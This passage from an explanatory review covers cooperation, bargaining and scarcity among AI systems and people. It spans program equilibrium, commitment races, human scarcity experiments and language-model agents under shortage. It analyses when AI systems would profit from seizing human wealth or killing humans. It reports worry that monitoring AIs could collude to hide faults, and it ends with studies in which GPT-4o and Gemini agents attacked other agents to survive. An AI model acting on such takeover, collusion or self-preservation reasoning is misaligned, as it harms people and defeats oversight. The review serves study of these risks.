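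This fear protects humans less the more they own. Suppose humans own a fraction *h* of all wealth, and AI systems take it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each system's wealth is then multiplied by 1/(1 − *h*). If each later loses everything with probability *q*, the seizure is profitable on average when *q* is less than *h*. If humans own half of all wealth, a 40 percent risk of being next does not deter AI systems, but if humans own 1 percent, a 2 percent risk does. Seizure is less attractive if it damages the economy. If humans own half of all wealth and seizing it destroys a fifth of the total, any risk above 37.5 percent deters AI systems.

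A clear boundary between humans and AI systems could lower *q*. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that law is stable partly because anyone planning to rob a minority must recruit allies, who may report the plan. If society is sharply divided, members of the stronger side are more likely to expect one another to join in, and they may treat the robbery as a special case that does not threaten them. The essay therefore favours a wide variety of AI systems and human–machine combinations under one set of laws. This counts against Goldstein's suggestion of a separate territory for AI systems, and perhaps against regulations that apply only to them.

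Assadi's historical examples also suggest that a shared legal order matters. British rulers in India let some royal families keep their lands until 1948, but colonists in Tasmania took everything from a people who shared no law with them and had no central authority to negotiate with. All these cases involve humans on both sides, and AI systems might be much better at acting together. Byrnes expects competent, selfish ones to agree to kill humans and divide their property. Assadi accepts that the protection would fail if AI systems coordinated perfectly or if one system became stronger than everyone else combined. But he expects AI systems to have their own coordination problems, because they may hide information from one another and be unable to bind themselves to promises.

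### How long moderate power could last

A slow rise in AI capabilities would give AI systems time to acquire property and come to rely on the law, but a sudden rise could make them powerful before this happened. The speed of the rise depends largely on whether AI systems that improve their own software set off an explosion of progress. In the model Assadi uses, this happens if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the software's efficiency. He thinks there may be about an even chance that recent AI research met that condition. But the supply of chips would be nearly fixed during such an explosion, so he puts the chance of one at 5 to 10 percent. This is his personal judgement, based on very noisy data.

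Humans could also try to lengthen the period. Salib and Goldstein suggest investing in defensive technology and in skills that complement those of AI systems. Regulators could stop AI systems from improving at certain tasks that humans do better, though humans would then lose the benefit of cheaper AI work. People could tell which skills to learn from the prices AI systems offered, but they might not retrain fast enough if those skills lost their value within a few years.

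Trade may fail before human work becomes worthless to AI systems if both sides can predict when that will happen, because cooperation can break down when the last round is known. In Salib and Goldstein's example, it takes 1,667 trades to outweigh the payoff from an attack. At 1,000 trades a year, that would take 20 months. An AI system would therefore do better to attack once it knew that fewer than 20 months remained, and humans who expected this would have a reason to attack first.

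## Binding commitments between AI systems

Assadi expects AI systems to have trouble making binding promises, but they may also have ways to do so that people lack. Nobody can inspect a person's intentions, and a person who promises to share can later change their mind. A program's code determines what it will do, and another program can read that code before acting. Two identical copies of a program will do the same thing if they receive the same input. A computer can also carry out a promise automatically, leaving no later chance to break it.

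People already use weaker versions of such commitments. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the examples of legal contracts, in which each party's promise depends on the other's, and sellers' promises to match any competitor's price. Price-matching promises can keep prices at the monopoly level, so they help sellers cooperate at their customers' expense. Commitments between AI systems could harm outsiders in the same way.

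### A program that cooperates only with its copy

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which players submit programs instead of choosing moves, and each program can read the other's text before it acts. In a program equilibrium, no player would gain by submitting a different program. In one of his examples, two programmers who share a computer each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Both benefit if both open their space, but each would prefer to use the other's and keep their own closed, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

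Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. With Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, each player gets 3000. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and gets at most 1000. Neither player gains by switching, and they cooperate in a single encounter without a court or future rounds.

Scarcity has less effect on cooperation under binding commitments than in a repeated game. Two copies of Tennenholtz's program still cooperate when a shortage raises the payoff of a one-sided attack, because a player who switches to attacking always faces a partner that attacks too. Cooperation is stable as long as mutual restraint is worth more than mutual attack.

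Readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two programs that always attack are also in equilibrium. The test for identical text is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two programs using this test defect against each other if one has an added comment, even though the comment doesn't change how it runs, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A programmer could list other acceptable programs, but would have to know all of them in advance.

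### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as FairBot's proof system proves only true statements.

It is hard to guess what two FairBots do when they meet, since each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first. The two programs cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It concerns formal systems that can do ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Let the statement be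 "both FairBots cooperate". The argument then runs as follows:

1. If the statement had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates. Both would then cooperate, and the statement would be true.
2. Step 1 follows from the text of the two programs, so the formal system can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both FairBots cooperate.
4. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

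Barasz and colleagues worked mainly with programs that can search for proofs without limit. Critch proved a version of their result for programs that check only proofs up to a certain length. If the limit is too low, two FairBots find no proof and defect, but if it is high enough, they cooperate. They can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would gain by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates. An AI agent that cooperated with everyone would do badly among programs like PrudentBot.

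Small changes to such programs can have surprising effects. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, matched a program of FairBot's type against one that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. FairBot defects and the other program cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite choices. Since no program can exploit FairBot, it must be the one that defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, found other pairs that cooperate when one would expect them to defect, and pairs that defect when one would expect them to cooperate. A designer who relied on intuition could easily build an agent that others exploit.

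### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also run its opponent's code to see what it does, instead of looking for a proof. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever reaches a decision. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that avoids this problem. With some small probability, it cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise, it simulates how its opponent acts against it and copies that action.

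If that probability is 5 percent, each level of simulation has a 5 percent chance of being the last, so there are 20 levels on average. The last level cooperates and every level above copies it, so two such programs always cooperate. An opponent that always attacks gets 5000 in 5 percent of cases and 1000 in the rest, an average of 1200, much less than the 3000 it would get by cooperating. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that the simulating program can also cooperate with programs that rely on proofs.

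Unlike the exact-copy program, the simulating program is sensitive to scarcity. If a one-sided attack is worth 9,000, an opponent that cooperates at random 70 percent of the time averages about 3,520, and the simulating program averages about 3,380. Both do better than they would under constant restraint, because at these payoffs the occasional attacks work as a crude form of taking turns. The opponent therefore has a reason not to cooperate every time.

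Simulation becomes difficult with more than two players. If three programs each simulate both of the others 95 percent of the time, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of simulations keeps growing. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, compare the result to a hydra. Simulations also use compute, which may be the resource the agents are trying to divide.

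### Many stable ways to divide a cluster

Tennenholtz proved that programs can stabilise any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it can guarantee itself. Every player submits the same program, which contains the agreed plan and a punishment for anyone whose program is different. The result resembles the folk theorem for repeated games, but it does not require the players to be patient. Even a side that gets only 1500 of the 6000 from mutual restraint keeps to the deal, because submitting a different program would leave it with at most 1000.

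Suppose two evenly matched agents want the same 100 chip-hours, and a fight would waste 60 of them. Each can expect 20 from fighting, so programs can stabilise any split that gives each agent more than 20, including 50–50 and 75–25. Binding commitments let the agents enforce a split once they have both chosen it, but they still have to agree on one, and each would prefer a different split.

### Commitment races

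An agent can try to settle the question by committing first. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who care only about consequences will give way to a credible commitment, so each wants to commit before the other. In the example of 100 chip-hours, suppose each agent can either commit to taking 60 or stay flexible.

| | B commits to 60 | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
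| A commits to 60 | 20 each | A 60, B 40 |
| A stays flexible | A 40, B 60 | 50 each |

This is a game of chicken. If B learns of A's commitment before making its own, B accepts 40, which is better than the 20 it could expect from a fight. If both commit without knowing of the other's commitment, their demands add up to 120 and neither can back down. The fight leaves each with 20 on average, although they could have had 50 each.

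If A thinks B will commit with probability *p*, A expects 20*p* + 60(1 − *p*) from committing and 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*) from staying flexible, so committing is better if *p* is below one third. In the equilibrium in which both choose at random, each commits a third of the time, and they fight one time in nine. The table shows how this changes if a fight wastes less.

| Chip-hours wasted by a fight | Each side's payoff from a fight | Chance that each commits | Chance of a fight | Average waste |
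|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 30 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 10 |
| 20 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

When fights are less destructive, commitment becomes so much more attractive that average waste rises. A shortage can have the same effect if it makes the chips more valuable without making fights more destructive.

In Kokotajlo's argument, "first" refers to what each agent has learned, not to clock time. Two AI systems could commit years before they meet. He imagines that both resolve to punish bullies but disagree about what counts as bullying. One judges by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get.

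Suppose two AI systems, A and B, are dividing 100 chip-hours. A could use all of them, B could use only 50, and a fight would destroy everything. The Nash solution gives each system 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two thirds of each system's maximum. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, each demands only what it considers fair, but their demands total about 117 chip-hours and they lose everything.

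One objection is that a capable AI system would see this danger and make a wiser commitment. Kokotajlo replies that AI systems would be under pressure to commit before thinking for long, because a system that waits may find that others have already committed. Another objection is that people seldom carry out devastating threats. He answers that an AI system could make such a threat credible simply by changing its own code. He presents these claims tentatively. He accepts that reputation usually protects people from bullies, since giving in once invites more threats, but thinks this may not be enough when the stakes are very high.

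### Conditional disclosure

Private information can prevent a deal even if both agents can make binding commitments, because it can lead them to disagree about the odds. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure, in which a program reveals its private information only to a program that has committed to use it in an acceptable way.

In the earlier example with $1,000 at stake, only B knew whether A's chance of winning a fight was 50 or 60 percent. A demanded $620, which led to a fight half the time. On average, A got $550 and B got $430. B would gain nothing by simply revealing that the chance was 50 percent, because A would then demand $520 and leave B with $480, the same as B could expect from fighting.

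Suppose instead that B's program reveals a 50 percent chance only to a program that will then demand no more than $510. When the chance is 50 percent, A gets $510 and B gets $490. When it is 60 percent, B reveals nothing and accepts A's demand for $620. There are no fights, and the averages rise to $565 for A and $435 for B.

B has to be able to prove what it reveals, or it could claim that the chance was 50 percent when it was 60. AI agents might prove such claims by showing each other their records or code. But the two could still clash over the terms of disclosure if, for example, B insisted on a limit of $490 instead of $510 and A refused to go below $515.

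### Safe Pareto improvements

Another proposal is to reduce the harm done when demands clash, as they sometimes will. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the agents' bargaining strategies that makes every party better off whatever those strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes work on the idea at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. One advantage is that the agents do not have to agree on what is fair.

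For example, two agents could agree to replace any fight over the 100 chip-hours with a coin toss for the whole stock. Each would then average 50 chip-hours per clash instead of 20. They could also use a harmless contest, like one that AI agents set up to settle a dispute in an experiment described later.

Making a clash less wasteful can leave the agents worse off if they change their demands in response. In the game above, each agent averages 46.7 chip-hours when a fight wastes 60. If a substitute wastes only 20, both agents always commit to demanding 60, and each gets 40. To be safe, the change has to leave the demands as they were. The agents' programs could choose their demands as if a clash still led to the original fight, and switch to the substitute only after the demands are set. Each agent would then average 48.9.

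Agents might still fail to adopt such a scheme because, DiGiovanni warns, they or the humans overseeing them might already have locked in incompatible commitments. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe strategies that guarantee each agent at least its least preferred deal if everyone uses them, and argue that sufficiently transparent agents would each have a reason to use them. If the only possible deals were 60–40 and 40–60, each agent would get at least 40. If the agents could choose any split, the guarantee would help little, because each agent's least preferred deal would be barely better than a fight.

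### Why bargaining may not reach an equilibrium

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) starts from program equilibrium but drops the assumption that players choose their programs simultaneously. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, first go through a preparation phase. Each can commit to limits on the program it will use, open or close channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or spend time thinking and developing better ways to commit. The phase ends when each knows which program the other has chosen.

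The programs then exchange demands and state what they will do if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. If not, each carries out its stated alternative, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. DiGiovanni's examples of what they might bargain over include compute, payment for AI systems' work and the goals of a successor that they train together.

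In a Nash equilibrium between two agents, Alice and Bob, each agent's program is a best response to the other's. Bob could make sure that his program is a best response by reading Alice's before choosing his own. But an agent that reads the other's program first is probably willing to adapt to it, so Alice has a reason to write a program that demands more from any agent that has read it.

Suppose Alice's program demands 70 of the 100 chip-hours if Bob looks at it, which leaves him 30. If he instead commits to demanding 50 without looking, he gets 50 if her program accepts and 20 if they fight. Not looking is better for Bob if he thinks her program has more than a one-in-three chance of accepting. Alice can reason the same way about Bob's program. Both may choose sensibly given their beliefs and still end up in a fight that either could have avoided by choosing a different program.

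Bob could write a program that lowers its demand whenever it detects a clash, but Alice's program could exploit that rule. Identical copies might avoid the problem, since each can expect the other to reach the same decision. Agents that share only general principles may interpret the evidence differently and make incompatible demands.

The model assumes that all commitments are credible and that neither agent has private information. It covers only two agents at a time, so it leaves out the effects of reputation. DiGiovanni also leaves out the choices of human developers, who might forbid their systems to make such commitments or train them to compromise.

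### How readable present AI systems are

Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. One system can check whether another has the same weights, but nobody has a method for proving from a large model's weights that it will cooperate. A model's behaviour also depends on its prompt, which is the written instructions and other text it receives, so two copies of a model can pursue opposite aims if their prompts differ.

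Cooper and colleagues suggest that the prompts could serve as the programs, with a language model interpreting them. Prompts are easy to read, but a model may not follow them reliably. An owner could also show the other side one prompt and then run a different one, or replace the model.

If this cheating can succeed, scarcity matters again. Suppose the other side detects a swapped program with probability *q*. With the original payoffs, an agent that swaps in an attacking program expects 1000*q* + 5000(1 − *q*), so honesty is better only if *q* is above 0.5. If a shortage raises the payoff of a one-sided attack to 9000, *q* has to be above 0.75. An operator that runs both agents can check which programs are running, but agents in different companies' data centres would need somebody they both trusted to check.

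Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that have only partial information about each other. They proved that if each player can always change its program's behaviour without the other noticing, the only stable outcomes are equilibria of the original game. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing an AI system beforehand helps only if the system cannot tell the tests from the real encounter.

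They also ran simulations with eight programs and varied how much of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity each program could remove. Some programs cooperated only if there was at least an 80 percent chance that they faced a suitable partner. When programs could remove 47 percent of the uncertainty, every program defected in equilibrium. At 48 percent, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only when they could identify their opponents exactly.

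The sharp threshold depends on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still supports cooperation, but there is no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between their toy programs and language models. They also treat cooperation as a danger, since two AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work might agree to hide each other's faults. Developers might therefore want to limit what such systems can learn about each other.

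Agents that cannot read each other could use a mediator, a third party that acts for any agent that hands over its decision. If both agents delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one does, the mediator defects on its behalf, so the other agent gains nothing by staying out. *CoopEval* (2026) tests six language models with four kinds of cooperation mechanism, and may be the first to use mediation with such agents. On a shared cluster, the scheduling software could act as the mediator.

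These methods don't carry over easily to dealings between humans and AI systems, because a human has no source code to show. Critch and colleagues note that companies can read one another's bylaws. A human institution could likewise make its rules partly readable, but its staff might break them. AI systems might therefore trust one another's commitments more than human promises.

### Tests of language models that read code

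Language models can write programs that are much easier to read than the models' own weights. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand such programs. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked each model whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

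The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 percent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Other models improved greatly when they reasoned step by step. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40 to 80 percent on the original code. Strategies that used chance were harder to predict. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. However, the task was easier than predicting a program that reads its opponent's code.

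In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play for them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and the agents could read each other's previous program before writing a new one. The games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which each player gained a point for collecting a coin of its own colour but lost two when its opponent took one.

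All three types generally earned most against the cooperative agents, but the other two types exploited these agents only moderately. The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. Cooperative agents often wrote defences against the opponent's previous program, while deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit that program and were the only type that often used feints.

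The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple strategies similar to tit for tat. Retaliation within each ten-round match could therefore explain much of the cooperation, without the commitments that program equilibrium requires. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier study in which transparent agents trained by trial and error did not learn to cooperate.

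They then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix.

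## Experiments with people, under scarcity and with machine partners

In most of the models so far, players care only about their own payoffs. People also care about fairness, avoiding guilt and what others expect of them, so they may respond to scarcity differently. Economists test this by having volunteers play games for real money. In some games, players share a common-pool resource. In others, called public goods games, each player can pay into a fund that benefits the whole group.

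Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether scarcity makes people less cooperative. Results from experiments with machine partners are more consistent, at least in Western countries, where people exploit a cooperative machine more readily than a cooperative person.

### When a shared stock starts small

In *Environmental versus Human-Induced Scarcity in the Commons*, Osés-Eraso, Udina and Viladrich-Grau (2007) gave 96 students in Spain a stock of points that they could use up. Groups of four played for up to 20 rounds without talking. In each round, every student divided 20 points between taking and conserving. Each point spent on taking earned the student 2 points and removed 3 from the stock. Each point spent on conserving earned 1 and added 0.75 to the stock. The game ended early if the stock ran out. Otherwise, the group shared whatever was left after the last round.

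A point spent on taking leaves the group 1 worse off, while a point spent on conserving leaves it 1.75 better off. But each student bears only a quarter of any change in the stock, so if the stock survives to the end, a point is worth 1.25 to a student who spends it on taking and about 1.19 to one who spends it on conserving.

| Starting stock | Taking per student per round that would just use up the stock in 20 rounds | Each student's earnings if nobody takes | Each student's earnings if all take as much as they can | Groups that ran out early |
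|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 12 | 1300 | 400 | 4 of 8 |
| 1200 | 8 | 1000 | 200 | 4 of 8 |
| 600 | 6 | 850 | 120 | 4 of 8 |

Students took less when the stock started smaller. On average, they took about as much as the stock could sustain for 20 rounds, but in every condition half the groups still used it up early.

Whether this counts as restraint depends on the measure. Students who started with 600 points took about half as much as those who started with 2400, but about twice as large a share of their stock. The choice of measure may be one reason studies disagree. Pfaff (2015) lists experiments in which people take less as a resource becomes scarcer, though not by enough to prevent its depletion, and others in which they take more.

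The students' behaviour also depended on how large the stock had been at the start. When 20 to 30 points remained per round left to play, students who started with 2400 points took 14.1 points a round on average, while those who started with 600 took 6.9. Habits formed while the stock was large may have persisted. But part of the gap comes from selection, because only groups that took a lot could have reduced the larger stock to that level.

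Osés-Eraso and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Rutte and colleagues, in which people took turns drawing on a stock. People took less when the stock was scarce, and they cut back more if the scarcity was natural than if other people had caused it. They may have less reason to hold back when they see that others have run down the stock.

### Herders on poor and richer land

Students in laboratory experiments experience scarcity for about an hour. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013), in *Resource scarcity, spite and cooperation*, instead studied 120 herders in southern Namibia, half of whom live on land that produces far less grazing than the other half's. The two areas have different soils, and people rarely move between them. Both groups share a language, a religion and a way of life, so scarcity is a plausible cause of differences in their behaviour.

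In one game, herders were paired anonymously and each received 10 Namibian dollars, about a quarter of a day's wage. Each could pay 1 dollar to destroy 5 dollars of their partner's money. Doing so brought no financial gain and did not stop the partner from doing the same. Of the 60 herders on poorer land, 24 destroyed their partner's money, compared with 14 of the 60 on richer land.

The journal version, *Resource scarcity and antisocial behavior* (2014), says this behaviour was twice as common on the poor land, but these figures make it about 1.7 times. The evidence is only moderately strong. If scarcity made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 4 percent of the time, or 8 percent counting gaps in either direction.

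The researchers also asked the herders what they expected their partners to do.

| Share who destroyed their partner's money | Poor land | Richer land |
|---|---|---|
| Those who expected their partner to destroy theirs | 93% | 69% |
| Those who did not | 22% | 7% |
| Everyone | 40% | 23% |

These percentages imply that about a quarter of the herders in each area expected their partner to destroy their money. The herders on the poor land were therefore no more fearful than the others, but they were more willing to do harm, whatever they expected their partner to do. Better information about a rival's intentions can prevent some of the fights in the bargaining model, but it would not remove this difference.

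The same herders also played a public goods game in groups of three. Each dollar that a player contributed paid 50 cents to every member, so the group gained but the contributor lost. Herders on the poor land gave 47 percent of their money and those on the richer land gave 45 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scarcity was associated with more willingness to harm others, but not with less cooperation.

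Prediger and colleagues suggest that people cooperate when they can create a large joint gain, but harm each other when there is nothing to gain and they fear falling behind. If so, scarcity may be more damaging in contests over influence, which are close to zero-sum, than in dealings over money.

They also caution that scarcity in their study was not severe enough to threaten survival. They cite research by the economist Edward Miguel in rural Tanzania, where murders of elderly women accused of witchcraft rise after droughts and floods ruin the harvest. The killers are typically relatives, so even family ties do not reliably prevent violence. This resembles the case in which a stock is too small to keep everyone alive.

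### Why the results disagree

Rules can reverse the effect of scarcity on cooperation. *Does the paradox of plenty exist?* (Leibbrandt and Lynham, 2017) reports experiments in which groups without regulatory institutions cooperated more when their shared pool was small, while groups with such institutions cooperated more when it was large. People were also more willing to regulate a large pool than a small one. Scarcity may therefore encourage restraint where there are no rules, but make people less willing to adopt rules that would help.

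The absence of rules cannot explain every result. In *Resource scarcity and democratic elections in commons dilemmas* (Gatiso, Vollan and Nuppenau, 2015), players in a game about cutting trees in a communal forest in Ethiopia cooperated less if they faced scarcity. Prediger and colleagues cite an experiment in which water users in Colombia also became less cooperative after severe shortages. They contrast these sudden shortages with the lasting scarcity in Namibia, which left cooperation intact. But the Spanish students took less when they too faced a new shortage, so the length of a shortage is only part of the explanation.

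Scarcity can also weaken punishment. Liang and Li (2026), in *When resources run short*, let people pay to punish someone who had divided money unfairly with a third person. Those under scarcity spent less on punishment, both in an experiment with 70 participants and in one that tested 41 participants twice, two months apart. The samples are small, but a field study of Afghan farmers also found less punishment in the lean season than after the harvest. Civai, Elbaek and Capraro (2024), in *Why scarcity can both increase and decrease prosocial behaviour*, interpret the farmers' leniency as cooperation, since villagers may later need leniency themselves.

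Punishing less, for whatever reason, makes cheating safer. The danger is greater if a shortage also raises the gain from a one-sided attack, because the two changes together can rule out peace even when neither would alone.

In the three experiments in *Scarcity and Cooperation*, people who were prompted to think about scarcity cooperated more than those prompted to think about abundance, but only if the people around them seemed highly cooperative. Otherwise, the difference was not significant. None of the participants experienced real deprivation, so the result concerns the effect of thinking about scarcity rather than the effect of an actual shortage.

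Civai and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences in their review. Scarcity draws people's attention to what they lack and leaves them less capacity to deliberate, so they rely more on habits, emotions and social expectations. They then tend to cooperate or act selfishly depending on which would provide what they lack.

Civai, Caserotti and colleagues (2022), in *How perceived scarcity predicted cooperation during early pandemic lockdown*, surveyed 900 people in the United Kingdom during the 2020 pandemic. Participants imagined contributing money, or hours outdoors, for everyone's benefit. A shortage of material goods was unrelated to cooperation. People who missed social contact were more willing to cooperate, while those who missed their freedom were less willing to stay indoors to shorten the lockdown.

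The review's explanation doesn't fit this last result well. In the imagined game, each eight-hour slot a person gave up would have ended the lockdown 16 hours earlier for everyone, so cooperation would have restored freedom too. People who felt confined may have cared more about going out right away. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody lost money or time by being generous.

Scarcity can also change whom people help. According to the review, people who feel short of money favour local charities more strongly over international ones, and a meta-analysis found that reminders of scarcity increase cheating only when the cheating benefits the cheater's own group. But rice farmers in Thailand and coffee farmers in Guatemala favoured their own group more when food or income was plentiful. The review suggests that scarcity encourages people to help outsiders who share their hardships and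 can be expected to return the favour.

Even severe need does not always make people less honest. Elbæk and Mitkidis predicted in *Honestly hungry* that hungry people would cheat more for money, but found that they did not.

### How people treat cooperative machines

All of this evidence comes from people dealing with other people. People may see the game differently with a machine partner, even if the payoffs are the same.

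*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) compared how people treated human and AI partners in nine experiments, using four classic games and a new one about returning favours (NOMIS Foundation, *Ophelia Deroy*). People expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human, but they cooperated less with it, though only when doing so served their own interests. They felt guilty about exploiting humans but not about exploiting AI.

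Guilt can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where restraint is the best reply to restraint. In Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, a person who attacks a peaceful partner gets 5000 instead of 3000, so the game changes if guilt about the attack feels as bad as losing more than 2000. Someone who feels this guilt towards humans but not towards machines would then play a stag hunt with humans and a prisoner's dilemma with machines. Scarcity could remove this difference by making it worthwhile to attack humans too. If the payoff of a one-sided attack rises to 9000, guilt has to feel as bad as losing more than 6000 to protect a peaceful human partner.

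Trust does not solve this problem, because in the original prisoner's dilemma, a person who becomes more confident that the other side will not attack has more reason to attack. Attacking gains 2000 against a peaceful partner but only 1000 against a hostile one. Showing people that an AI system is harmless could therefore make them more willing to exploit it. In a stag hunt, the same confidence would give them more reason not to attack.

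In road traffic, for example, a gap between cars is a resource that only one car can use at a time, and a self-driving car that always gives way encourages human drivers to cut in. Karpus and colleagues warn that people could exploit such cars, and robots they work alongside, in this way.

Enforcement might make people cooperate with AI systems when guilt does not. People in these experiments treated AI worse than humans only when they gained by it, so removing the gain should remove much of the difference. Enforceable contracts can do this, so they could matter more between humans and AI systems than between humans, who often keep deals without them. An AI system could also retaliate by refusing further work, but its developer may not want it to punish customers.

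People's readiness to exploit machines varies between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, tested people in the United States and Japan in two classic games. The Americans cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with humans, but the Japanese did not. According to *Philosophy*, an account from LMU Munich, where some of the researchers work, they think the reason is guilt, which people in Japan feel equally whether they mistreat a person or a well-meaning robot. If that is right, how people treat machines depends partly on culture and could change.

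### When people learn that a partner is a bot

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency-efficiency tradeoff in human-machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot. They told some participants the truth about their partner and misled others. Bots got people to cooperate more than human partners did, but this advantage disappeared when people knew they were playing with a bot.

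People who knew that their partner was a bot did not overcome their initial prejudice against it, even as it cooperated round after round. In repeated dealings, a machine may therefore benefit less from a good record than a human would.

Openness therefore affects cooperation between programs differently from cooperation between people and bots. Readable code helps programs cooperate because each can check what the other will do. In this experiment, people learned what kind of partner they had but gained no proof of how it would behave. A bot could keep its advantage by posing as human, but a long-term bargain would then depend on a deception that people might discover. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues conclude that society must decide how much cooperation it is willing to give up for transparency.

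The 2019 and 2021 experiments came before chatbots were in wide use. People who now talk with AI systems every day might treat them more like human partners or become more used to giving them orders.

### Machines with nothing at stake

The machines in these experiments did not need what they were playing for. A bot that loses a round of the prisoner's dilemma does not run short of electricity or chips, so a person who exploits it does not deprive it of anything it could have used. An AI agent that had to pay for its own computing time could lose resources it needed.

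People might feel more guilt about exploiting such an agent if their choice could shut it down. They might feel less if they saw the agent as an outsider competing for chips they needed themselves. None of the studies of scarcity or of machine partners varied both scarcity and the type of partner, so they can't show how the two combine.

The agent's behaviour is just as uncertain. A bot in an experiment follows the strategy a researcher chose, whereas an AI system with its own aims might retaliate, hide its intentions or try to make itself harder to replace. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) simulated AI agents that needed power to survive and could take it from hospitals and homes, but no people took part. In a fuller test, a person and an AI agent would draw on the same limited budget. The person would face real losses, and the agent's run would end if its share ran out.

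## Experiments that put AI agents under scarcity

Researchers have made AI agents run short of apples, power, food and paid work to see how they treat one another. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind had two agents learn by trial and error to collect apples in a simple video game, where each could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game. The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce and rarely when they were plentiful. Later experiments mostly use language models, which read a description of the situation and reply with an action. In GovSim, a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues, most groups of language models used up a shared renewable resource.

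Results from these experiments are easy to misread. An agent may be able to survive only at another's expense if the stock is too small to keep everyone alive, but when the stock is large enough to share, all the agents can survive by cooperating. Agents that fail to cooperate in the second case may be selfish, or they may have failed to work out how much each could take. No people took part in the language-model experiments below, so any humans in them are imaginary.

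### When there is not enough for both

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents under a true shortage in a simulation resembling Sugarscape, a classic computer model in which agents gather food on a grid. Agents use energy at every step and die when it runs out. They can share energy or kill another agent for its energy. The prompt described these rules but set no goal. In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other energy to gather. An agent that stayed still used one unit per step, so it could last about 20 steps, or up to about 40 if it killed the other at once.

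GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of its trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in half of theirs. One attacker wrote to its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83 percent of its trials.

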